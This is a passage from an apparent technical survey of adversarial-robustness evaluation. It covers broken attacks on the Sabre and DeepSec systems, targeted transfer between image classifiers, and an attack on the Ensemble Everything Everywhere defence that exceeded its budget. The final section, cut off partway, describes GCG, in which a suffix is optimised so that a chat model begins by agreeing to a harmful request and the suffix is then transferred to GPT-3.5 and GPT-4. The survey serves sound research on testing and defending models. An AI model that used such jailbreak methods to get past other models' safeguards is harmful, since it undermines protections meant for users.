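Carlini removed the wrapper and changed nothing else. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy fell below 5%, and it reached 0% when he increased the number of steps from 7 to 100. On CIFAR-10 it also fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras wrote that they had used BPDA only to ensure the system was differentiable, whatever the implementation details.

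### Three revisions

Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result and changed the code, and they did so twice more after further attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Release | Obstacle to the attack | Change to the attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the wrapper discards the filter's gradient | remove the wrapper | 89% (published) | 0% |
| Second | a rounding function has a slope of the wrong sign | treat the slope as 1 | not reported | 0% |
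| Third, May 2024 | rounding to eight levels gives a gradient of zero | skip the rounding during the search | 90% | 0% |
| Fourth, June 2024 | PGD steps raise accuracy | reverse the steps | 100% | 4% |

The second release rounded pixels before classification, to 0 or 1 on MNIST and to one decimal place on CIFAR-10. Ordinary rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so Diallo and Patras wrote a version that was meant to be differentiable. For a scaled pixel value $u$, their code returns

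$$\lfloor u \rfloor + r - c\,u ,$$

where $r$ is 0 or 1 and $c$ is a small constant. The first two terms are flat between jumps, which leaves a slope of $-c$. Because PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, even a tiny $c$ is enough to turn every step around, away from the adversarial images.

With that repaired, the attack still succeeded on only 21% of MNIST images. The remaining robustness is probably real, because the budget lets a black pixel rise from 0 to 0.3 and rounding returns it to 0. But rounding was a known defence, and work from 2017 had reported that attacks succeeded 13% of the time against rounding alone, so Sabre seemed to add nothing. When Carlini changed the MNIST rounding to one decimal place, the attack succeeded every time. This release had no trained CIFAR-10 model available, so he got his CIFAR-10 result from a model he trained with the published code. The third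 release included a trained model, and he broke it on the day it appeared.

Diallo and Patras had earlier called rounding a necessary component that they had left out by accident. For the fourth release, they removed all the rounding and stated that this code matched the original experiments. Carlini argues that it can't be the original code either, because its PGD evaluation gives 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the paper reported 93%. He didn't establish why the steps pointed the wrong way. He sent Diallo and Patras the adversarial images so that they could check the 4%, but they hadn't done so when he published, so only his run supports that number.

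### DeepSec

DeepSec, a platform that Ling and colleagues published at the same conference in 2019, reimplements many attacks and defences behind one interface. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), Carlini points to a table in which an attacker on MNIST is less likely to succeed with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini attributes a reversal in the same table to FGSM, which would make it an example of the single-step exception.

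DeepSec's FGSM was also weaker than it should have been. Ling and colleagues reported a success rate of 30.4% on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, while Carlini reached 66% on their model with his own implementation. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Carlini ran their code 16 times and got a mean of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations away. In a check of the relations, though, a reversal of 10 points between two such runs could easily be noise, because their difference has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points.

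Another apparent violation arose because two success rates had different denominators. LLC is a single-step attack that aims for the class the model considers least likely, and ILLC is its iterative version. Against an adversarially trained model, LLC seemed to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%. But DeepSec built its attack images on an undefended model and tried only the successful ones on the defended model. Out of 1,000 attempts each, LLC had produced 134 successful images and ILLC 1,000, so LLC fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times. If the untried images count as failures, ILLC does better, succeeding in 16.3% of all attempts compared with 5.2% for LLC.

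This design also means that DeepSec measured transfer, although its paper called the setting white-box, the usual term for full access. Carlini (2019) raised this on the project's GitHub page in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. The maintainer replied that the paper assumes an attacker who knows the model but not the defence, and that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best one. Both statements are fair, but a failed transfer is still not evidence that a direct attack would fail. Carlini reported that a conference speaker had already quoted DeepSec to argue that defences work in the white-box setting.

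### From contradiction to cause

A violated relation shows that something is wrong, but not where the error is. In both papers, a many-step attack appeared to do worse than a single-step one. In Sabre the cause was probably the discarded gradient, and in DeepSec it was the way of counting. Finding these causes required reading the code or the method.

A broken attack can also pass some of the checks. In Sabre's third release the gradient was zero, so PGD made no progress. Changing the number of steps or the size of the budget would have made no difference, so the attack would have passed the checks that more steps and a larger budget don't make it weaker. Testing with an unlimited budget would have exposed the fault, because accuracy would have stayed near 90% instead of falling to 0%.

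A weak attack can even pass every check. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of images with a budget of 0.01, 45% with 0.03 and 100% without a limit. At 0.03, a single step succeeds on 25%, transferred images on 15% and random noise on 5%, and the direct attack also succeeds on every image where any of these does. These results pass every check, yet a better attack might succeed on 95% at the same budget. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not.

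## Targeted attacks between image classifiers: near-zero transfer from searches stopped early

A targeted attack is meant to make a classifier output one chosen wrong class, such as "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Targeted transfer is harder because two models have to output the same wrong class, and an ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes for each image. Better searches overturned much of the evidence that had led researchers to believe for several years that targeted attacks hardly transfer at all. That evidence had passed most of the checks described so far.

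### A near-zero with a working source attack

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet photographs that three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all labelled correctly. They gave each photograph a target class far in meaning from the true one, optimised the attack on one network and tested the result on the other four. Every attack worked on its source network, but transfer rates to the other networks were between 0% and 4%.

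Their untargeted attacks, which served as a positive control, fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time, so the images were arriving intact and the scoring worked. The loss had converged after 100 steps, and larger changes to the images did not help. The success rate for targeted attacks never exceeded 10%, even when the team counted any attack that put the goal class among the target network's top five predictions.

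A second experiment in the same paper showed that the models only partly explained the near-zero transfer. The team optimised each image on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth, and between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50) of the images transferred. These images had changed more than the earlier ones, by about 30 instead of 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. But larger changes had not helped the single-network attacks, so the extra networks probably made most of the difference. Images that a new model would assign to the goal class did exist, but the search on a single network was not finding them.

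### From 20 steps to 300

Later studies mostly accepted that simple targeted attacks do not transfer, and some turned to compute-intensive methods that train extra models for each target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, noticed that these studies usually stopped the simple attacks after 20 steps or fewer. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but the targeted attacks in their paper needed far more.

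They ran attacks between four classifiers on 1,000 images, using up to 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They also compared cross-entropy, the usual negative log-probability loss, with a logit loss, the negative of the goal class's logit. The table gives the transfer rate over all attempts.

| Source → target | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | 100 | 300 | Logit loss, 20 steps | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
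| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet50 → VGG16 | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| ResNet50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet121 → ResNet50 | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |
| VGG16 → DenseNet121 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 13.2% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet121 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.3% |

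In the first row, the two losses are 2.4 points apart after 20 steps and 30 points apart after 300. Stopping early can also reverse the ranking of two losses. When the source was a group of similar networks, a third loss, Po+Trip, beat cross-entropy by about five points after 20 steps but trailed it by about three points after 100.

The row from VGG16 to DenseNet121 is the most worrying for anyone who reports a zero. With cross-entropy, 5 of the 1,000 images transferred after 20 steps and only 1 after 300, whereas 132 transferred with the logit loss. A researcher who checked the cross-entropy result by running the attack for longer would have wrongly become more confident that the models share no weakness.

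All the attacks in the table also resized and padded the image at random before computing each gradient, which keeps the search from relying on quirks of the source model. Zhao and colleagues found that without this randomisation, targeted transfer stayed poor even in long runs. Liu and colleagues had used 100 steps without it, so running their attack longer would probably not have changed their result.

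A later paper, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), also reports cross-entropy rates within 2.5 points of the 300-step results for all six pairs with ResNet50 or DenseNet121 as the source. Adding a stage that adjusts the finished image using the source model's internal features raised transfer from DenseNet121 to VGG16 from 11.3% to 50.3%, so the low cross-entropy rate was not the upper limit for that pair of models.

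The choice of goal class also matters. When Zhao and colleagues aimed for the class the model ranked second, cross-entropy transferred 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked class, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. Testing only easy goals would therefore have led to the wrong choice of loss. Untargeted tests can hide the difference altogether. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, attacks with either loss removed the correct label for 51 of 100 images, but the logit loss produced the goal label for 18 and cross-entropy for only 7.

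### Why cross-entropy stalls

Write $z_t$ for the goal class's logit and $p_t$ for its probability. Then

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_t - 1 .$$

Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the goal class's logit is −0.9 when that class has a probability of 10%, but only −0.01 when it has a probability of 99%. The logit loss is $-z_t$, so its gradient is −1 however confident the model becomes. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference in transfer to this difference in gradients. In their plots, the cross-entropy loss quickly approaches zero, while the logit loss keeps falling for the whole run. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes the same stall in the goal class's lead over the other classes, which soon stops growing under cross-entropy.

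A smaller gradient can't be the full explanation, however, because PGD keeps only the signs. The gradient that reaches the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p_t)\Big(-\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla_x z_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t} .$$

The factor $1-p_t$ shrinks every entry of the gradient equally, without changing any entry's sign. The attacks also used momentum, but this makes no difference because the paper's formula first scales each gradient to the same total size.

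The stall could also come from the rounding that gave defensive distillation its zero gradients, or from the direction of each step. The bracket shows that part of each cross-entropy step pushes down the competing classes, while the logit loss only pushes the goal class up. Zhao and colleagues also tested C&W, an older loss that works on logits but pushes down competitors. It transferred consistently worse than the plain logit loss, and they suspect that the pushing down gets in the way. This suggests that direction matters, though it doesn't rule out rounding.

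### Transfer can rise after source success has stopped

An attack needs only a small lead for the goal class to succeed on the source model, but it may need a much larger one to transfer. Suppose that only two classes matter and that the goal class's logit leads by $m$, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. An image with a lead of 4.6 then has a probability of 99%, and one with a lead of 9.2 has 99.99%. Both succeed on the source model, and their cross-entropy losses differ by only 0.01. If the lead is always 7 lower on the target model, the first image fails there because the goal class is behind by 2.4, while the second succeeds with a lead of 2.2.

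A loss curve usually won't show this difference. If the goal class starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.91. At 99%, the loss is 0.01, so any further improvement is at most 0.15% of the total. The convergence indicator I4 has a threshold of 1%, so it would not fire. Real attacks behave similarly. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues describe both losses as equally perfect on the source model, although the logit loss gave the goal class far higher confidence on the target model.

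A researcher therefore needs to plot the transfer rate, as well as the loss, against the number of steps. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, recommend this for every transfer attack, partly because transfer can also fall as steps increase. In their untargeted tests on 5,000 images, attacks with momentum transferred best within 10 steps, and further steps sometimes reduced transfer, so a single long run could understate it too.

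Reporting the best point on such a curve slightly inflates the transfer rate, because the researcher has used the target's outputs to choose when to stop. This bias doesn't undermine a claim of zero transfer, which is stronger if even the best point is zero. A flat curve is still weaker evidence than it looks, as the VGG16 example shows. A later case on image jailbreaks includes attacks that stayed at zero when run for longer.

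### The source model can cause a false zero

Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack from random noise with no perturbation budget. The resulting images began to show recognisable features of the target class, and with the logit loss, 84.1% of them transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. The researchers concluded that targeted transfer depends on features that different models share. If so, even an attack with a good search may fail to transfer because its source model relies on features that few other models use.

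Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this by varying the source network while keeping the attack fixed at 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. The sources were ResNet50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The robustness parameter in the table is the size of the changes that the source network was trained to withstand, and 0 means ordinary training. All rates are for the logit loss.

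| Target model | Source with parameter 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

ViT is a transformer, an architecture very different from ResNet50, and CLIP learned from images paired with text instead of class labels. About 4 of the 1,000 attacks transferred to CLIP with the ordinary source model, compared with 267 with a more robust one. The first result could easily have been accepted as a real difference between the models, because the search was long and used the better loss.

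Springer and colleagues attribute this to the features each network uses. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile patterns that tiny changes can alter and that differ between networks. Slight robustness pushes the source towards features that overlap with those of every network they tested. They suggest that a source with too much robustness does not rely on fragile patterns that the targets still use, so transfer falls again, as the first three rows show. All their sources were ResNet50 networks, so the result is less certain for other architectures.

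The Inception-v3 row has a different problem, which is that two teams got very different rates with nominally the same models, loss, budget and number of steps. With an ordinary ResNet50 source, Springer and colleagues measured 43.6% and Zhao and colleagues measured 9.4%. On VGG16, Springer and colleagues got the lower rate, 40.0% compared with 62.7%. The two teams used different images and goal classes, and probably different trained copies of the networks. Zhao and colleagues had suggested that Inception's complicated architecture might make it hard to attack, but the 43.6% result makes this explanation doubtful.

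### Targets that still resist

By 2026, targeted attacks could transfer between ordinary classifiers at very high rates. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many published attacks under the same conditions, with 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. With a ResNet-50 source, the best attack, L2T, transferred to VGG-16 80.5% of the time, to Inception-v3 79.4% and to ViT 41.5%. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which pushes many parts of the image toward the target class at once, transferred to the same three models 64.2%, 44.5% and 23.0% of the time. Another attack, SU, matched L2T's 100% success rate on the source but transferred to VGG-16 only 6.2% of the time.

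One of the benchmark's baselines shows why source success is still worth reporting. Its version of the logit attack worked on the source only 57.2% of the time and transferred to VGG-16 in 22.8% of all attempts, far below the 62.7% in the original paper. At most 40% of the attacks that worked on the source also transferred, so low source success doesn't account for the whole gap. The benchmark normally adds momentum to attacks of this type but not random resizing, which could explain much of the shortfall. Different model weights may also contribute. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used model library, has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so two papers that both report attacking "ResNet-50" may have used different weights.

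Against some defended targets, transfer stayed near zero even after all 300 steps. Almost every attack scored 0.4% or less on an adversarially trained model and on a model that uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. On DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, the best ordinary result was 2.9%. The benchmark lists an attack called OPS at 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on VGG-16. Most untargeted attacks in the benchmark score between about 40% and 50% on the adversarially trained model, so the OPS row may contain untargeted results by mistake.

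These low rates are more convincing than the one from 2016 because dozens of stronger attacks produced them. But most of the attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 as their source. Springer and colleagues found that success against adversarially trained targets rose substantially as the source became more robust, so the result for adversarially trained models may be another false zero. The evidence on DiffPure is also mixed, since the 2022 evaluation found it surprisingly vulnerable to untargeted attacks that make smooth changes to the image.

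When a defence processes the image first, an attack may fail only because the processing erased the perturbation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* that small disturbances such as JPEG compression can stop transferred attacks from working, especially targeted ones. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, as a real attacker would have to. PNG is safer, because JPG compression could itself reduce a working targeted attack's transfer rate to zero.

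## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: an attack too weak, then an attack outside the rules

In 2024, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" proposed an image defence and overestimated its robustness because the attack used to test it was too weak. Later that year, a second team trying to break the defence underestimated its robustness because their attack changed the images by up to 20 times the permitted amount. Most of the checks described so far test for attacks that fail when they should succeed, so they helped with the first error but not the second.

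In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a classifier that judges images the way people do. In an Alignment Forum post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), Fort called the project a "baby version" of the problem of aligning AI in general.

### How the defence works

The network receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. The defence adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The idea comes from the human eye, which makes tiny involuntary movements that keep changing the image it receives.

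The defence also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the last layer classify a photograph of a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still classify it as a dog. They trained a small linear classifier on each layer and combined the predictions, so an attacker has to fool many layers at once.

They call the combining rule CrossMax. Suppose three predictors give the classes (dog, car) the logits (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 12), because an attack has fooled the third. The averages are 2.3 for dog and 5 for car, so one fooled predictor decides the answer. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all its logits, which gives (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts the highest value that any predictor gives to each class, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. Finally it takes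 the median for each class, 0 for dog and −1 for car, and the answer is dog. (When the predictors are layers of a single network, the rule takes a value near the top, such as the third-highest, instead of the median.)

The same example shows why this makes a gradient attack harder. The −1 for car comes from the second predictor alone. If the attacker raises the first predictor's logit for car from 1 to 2, the median stays at −1, so the gradient through that predictor is zero, even though fooling it would help the attacker. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended something like this, and describe a "cat-and-mouse-like setup" in which the predictor that supplies the value changes as the attacker tries to raise it.

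Fort and Lakshminarayanan evaluated the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A combination of three defended networks had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard had 73.7% and 42.7%, and the new defence needed no adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 points. They did not tune the defence against this final test, which is good practice, but they ran the attack with its default settings, so nobody had adapted it to the defence.

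### Signs of gradient masking

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reran AutoAttack on a public version of the defence and measured robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The team, which included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences, suspected that the noise and the combining rule were masking the gradient.

They plotted the loss surface. Such a plot shows the loss over a grid of points around the original image, which is changed in two directions, often the gradient and a random direction. The surface is a smooth slope when a model is easy to search, but here it was full of spikes. The noise changes from one call to the next, and CrossMax switches between predictors, so the loss jumps much as it did for k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack's randomised version already averages gradients over repeated calls (expectation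 over transformation), but that was evidently not enough.

A loss-surface plot is easy to over-interpret. It covers only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images. The choice of scale can make almost any surface look rough, so the plot needs a comparison with one from a model whose robustness is well established. Even a truly rough surface shows only that the search is hard, not that there are adversarial examples to find.

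Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of the model without CrossMax, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. The images fooled it more often than a direct attack did, which breaks the rule that direct attacks should do at least as well as transferred ones. The direct attack had therefore missed some adversarial inputs.

The earlier case of JPEG compression was the opposite, since attacking a copy without the compression step gave poor results and attacking the full system worked. This is probably because compression can erase the attacker's changes to a finished image, while CrossMax doesn't change the image and only makes the search harder. An attacker can therefore leave CrossMax out until the end with little disadvantage. In the example above, a plain average would pass a third of the gradient through each predictor, and progress on the first one would count.

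Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered gradient masking themselves. In a CIFAR-100 version with light adversarial training, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average, and robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that it would have fallen much further if CrossMax had been accidentally masking gradients. But a drop of 19 points fits both explanations, since the averaged model could be less robust, or its gradients could just be easier for an attack to follow. Both versions also kept the noise, and the adversarial training would have left some real robustness. They did not report attacking the averaged model and testing the resulting images on the original, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

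### A test with a planted answer

Zhang and colleagues also ran the positive control that Zimmermann and colleagues designed, in which the attack has to find a planted adversarial input. In detail, it works like this for each clean image:

1. Draw 999 randomly altered copies from inside the budget, and one copy in which every pixel has changed by exactly the full budget.
2. Run all of them through the model, stopping before its last layer, and record the features (the numbers that the last layer would receive).
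3. Train a new last layer with two outputs to separate the fully altered copy from the rest. If it can't do this without error, skip the image.
4. Move the new layer's threshold close to the fully altered copy, so that few other inputs count as adversarial, and rescale its weights so that the logits have the same range as before.
5. Run the original attack on this modified model, starting from the clean image. It succeeds if it finds any input within the budget that the new layer groups with the fully altered copy.
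6. Let a random search try the same problem 400 times.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this for 512 images per defence and set the pass mark at 95%. Everything below the last layer stays the same, so any noise or flat gradients there still hinder the attack. A defence that combines several readouts needs an adapted test. For one such defence, they trained a set of two-output layers, and CrossMax would need something similar.

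The random search guards against a test that is too easy. If 400 random guesses find the planted input nearly as often as the attack does, a high score is weak evidence that the attack works. A test that is too hard can also mislead, because a good attack might fail it, so the recommended procedure is to start with the hardest setting and make the test easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that doesn't reach that success rate at any setting has failed the test.

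Their results on earlier defences show how a low attack score can reveal a specific bug. The original attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 4%. The evaluation code had left the batch normalisation layers in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Freezing those layers and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%.

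Another defence, by Yang and colleagues, has a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. For such defences, the test has two versions, one with a planted input that the detector accepts and one with a planted input that it flags. An attack that accounts for the detector should find both inputs, but the original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

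The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere found the planted input in only 60% of trials, although the input was present in every trial.

That 60% can't be used as a correction factor, because a planted input can be easier or harder to find than a natural one. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack left 52.1% of the images misclassified. If those are 60% of the breakable images, about 87% of all images are breakable and the true robust accuracy is 13%, very close to the 13.6% that a better attack later measured. But that agreement is luck, since the same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 36% and the better attack measured 10.9%. The test is only meant for checking whether an attack deserves any trust.

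Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Two of the 13 evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined passed despite being flawed. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack pushed each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test uses a modified model that labels every clean image correctly, so it could not reveal this mistake. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test any harder. Four of the improved attacks that broke their defences scored below 95% on the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

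### A budget that restarted every round

Zhang and colleagues then built their own attack from standard techniques for dealing with masked gradients. It ran in up to 20 rounds, each refining the output of the previous one. In their first report, in November 2024, they put the defence's robust accuracy near zero.

Refining an attack in rounds is legitimate if every round measures the budget from the original image. Theirs measured it from the image that the previous round had produced. Write $x_0$ for the original, $x_n$ for the image after $n$ rounds and $\varepsilon$ for the budget of 8/255. Each round kept $x_i$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x_{i-1}$, which guarantees only that

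$$\|x_n - x_0\|_\infty \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - x_{i-1}\|_\infty \;\le\; n\varepsilon .$$

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured the growth in a replication of the code. The numbers are the largest change to any pixel, in units of 1/255.

| Round | Permitted | Ceiling with the bug | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
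| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 30.5 |

The measurements fall slightly below the ceiling because a pixel reaches it only if every round pushes that pixel the full distance in the same direction. The ceiling passes 127.5 in the sixteenth round and reaches 160 after 20. Once it passes 127.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which is the possibility that set the 10% limit in the Sabre case. A near-zero result would then not be evidence about the defence.

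The bug was hard to see in the code because the PGD function was correct. It clamped its output to within 8/255 of the image it received, so an automatic check inside the function would have passed in every round. The error was in the loop that called the function, which gave it the wrong image.

The attack didn't stall, do worse than random noise or get weaker with more steps, so the symptoms from the earlier cases wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Looking at the images would have helped. Fort reproduces one with a change of 83/255, and the damage is obvious.

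Fort found the error by trying to reproduce the result. He wrote his own version of the attack that strictly tracked the perturbation, got inconsistent results, and then read the team's code. Zhang agreed with his diagnosis on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later.

### The corrected figures

The revised version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* admits the bug and reports robust accuracy of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

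| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack on three combined networks | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack rerun on the public version | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first report (budget exceeded) | near 0% | near 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort, own attack on a stronger network (preliminary) | not reported | over 20% |

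A valid attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the AutoAttack rerun overestimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 51 points, while the first report underestimated it by at most 11. The correction did not change the conclusion that the defence had been badly overrated.

The true figures may be even lower. The defence comes out more robust on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which is a little odd because CIFAR-100 is the harder dataset and the best adversarially trained models score about 31 points lower on it. One possible reason is that the corrected attack still misses more adversarial inputs on CIFAR-100.

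Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues tested a simple demonstration model from a public notebook. He attacked a stronger one, which combines predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet152, and measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with the budget properly enforced. This is compatible with 13.6% on a weaker model. The result is preliminary and comes from the defence's own designer, whose note gives few details of the attack, so another team might well measure a lower figure. Even if the result holds, a figure close to 20% would be less than half the 46.3% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan first reported for a single defended ResNet152. Fort calls the remaining robustness "non-trivial", which seems fair, but it is well below the 42.7% that adversarial training had already achieved.

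### Scoring the saved images separately

For the corrected evaluation, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and scored them with a separate script, which a skeptical reader can run without understanding the attack. The script has to load the original images directly from the dataset, because any variable called "original" in the attack code might hold the wrong image, as it did here. It can then compute the largest pixel difference between each original and its finished image, confirm that the pixel values are valid and classify the finished image with a fresh copy of the model. For 8-bit images, a budget of 8/255 is exactly eight brightness levels, so the script can compare whole numbers and avoid rounding disputes.

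A script that scores attacks on a randomised model should classify each image many times and report the average. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the headline robust accuracy is 64.1%, but the columns for AutoAttack's two component attacks show 51.6% and 44.5%. A combined attack shouldn't leave accuracy higher than its parts do. The likely explanation is that the lower figures count an image as broken once the search has fooled the model, while the headline figure comes from classifying the finished images again with new noise, when some of them no longer fool the model.

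In a transfer test, exceeding the budget can cause a false zero, just as forbidden tokens can in a text attack. If an attack relies on changes of 30/255 and the code that sends images to the target clips them to 8/255, the source success rate could be close to 100% and the transfer rate 0%. Running the separate script on the source model with the exact images the target receives would reveal the problem.

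### Why recognisable perturbations were convincing

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack images in the original paper may have been even more persuasive than its benchmark scores. Attacks on an ordinary classifier usually add something that looks like static, but attacks on this defence produced recognisable pictures. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to turn a photograph of a pear into an apple, the search added an edge that split the fruit into two apples. In another image, a cloud became the snow on a mountain. Starting from plain grey, the search produced recognisable images for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

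Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. They inspire confidence because masked gradients would seem more likely to leave the search with nothing useful to follow. Fort and Lakshminarayanan went further and hypothesized that a model whose attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

But they made the pictures of the pear and the cloud with changes of up to 128/255, 16 times the limit in the robustness test, and took 400 steps. Another example, a bicycle that turns into a snake, used 64/255. Over such distances, small-scale roughness in the loss probably averages out, leaving the search to follow the general direction. The pictures are good evidence that the gradient is useful over a long search, and they rule out a fault like that of defensive distillation, where the gradient was zero. But robust accuracy at 8/255 depends on the loss much closer to the original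 image, where Zhang and colleagues found the spikes.

The same paper also contains a counterexample of sorts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan produced recognisable pictures from seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers attacked together, and from CLIP models, with no defence in place. Their attack built the change to the image from several resolutions and added noise and small shifts during the search. With CLIP, a plain search gave only static. Adding noise gave a hint of structure, shifts brought out the shapes of buildings, and using every resolution gave a clear picture of Cambridge. The defence relies mainly on the same techniques, but applies them in the model. So the pictures seem to come from the techniques, whether they are in the model or the attack, and using them in an attack does not make an ordinary classifier robust.

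A typical attack on an ordinary classifier still produces static, and defenders of the hypothesis could reply that their claim is about typical attacks. But the comparison is uneven, because a typical attack on this defence has to pass through its built-in noise and resolutions, which help the attack in a way that an ordinary classifier doesn't.

Fort has since made a different argument, about images within the budget. In a lecture at EPFL in November 2024, he showed the audience two images that had fooled a strong version of the defence at 8/255, along with a short list of possible classes. Like the model, most of the audience called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain. He argues that if an attack changes what people see, counting the model's answer as an error is misleading.

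He has a point about the budget, which is only a stand-in for "too small to change what the picture shows" and may be a poor one for images 32 pixels across. But two images at a lecture can't show how often attacks within the budget change what the picture shows. A researcher could take a random sample of successful attacks, show people either the original or the altered image with the same list of classes, and count how often their answers differ. The researcher would also need to do this for an adversarially trained model, because more lenient scoring would raise its robust accuracy too.

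## Adversarial suffixes between chat models: reproducing the original result before reporting zero

In 2023, the developers of GCG reported that suffixes optimised on small open chat models also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2024, a second team ran GCG on a wider set of open models and found three on which the transferred suffixes never worked. The team had reproduced parts of the original study with their own code, so a completely broken attack can't explain the zeros. But some of their transfer tests had little chance of succeeding, because the suffixes had already failed on the models they were optimised on.

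### The 2023 result

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave the search a narrow goal. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request, because a model that begins this way usually carries on. If $x$ is the prompt with its suffix and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of that opening, the loss is

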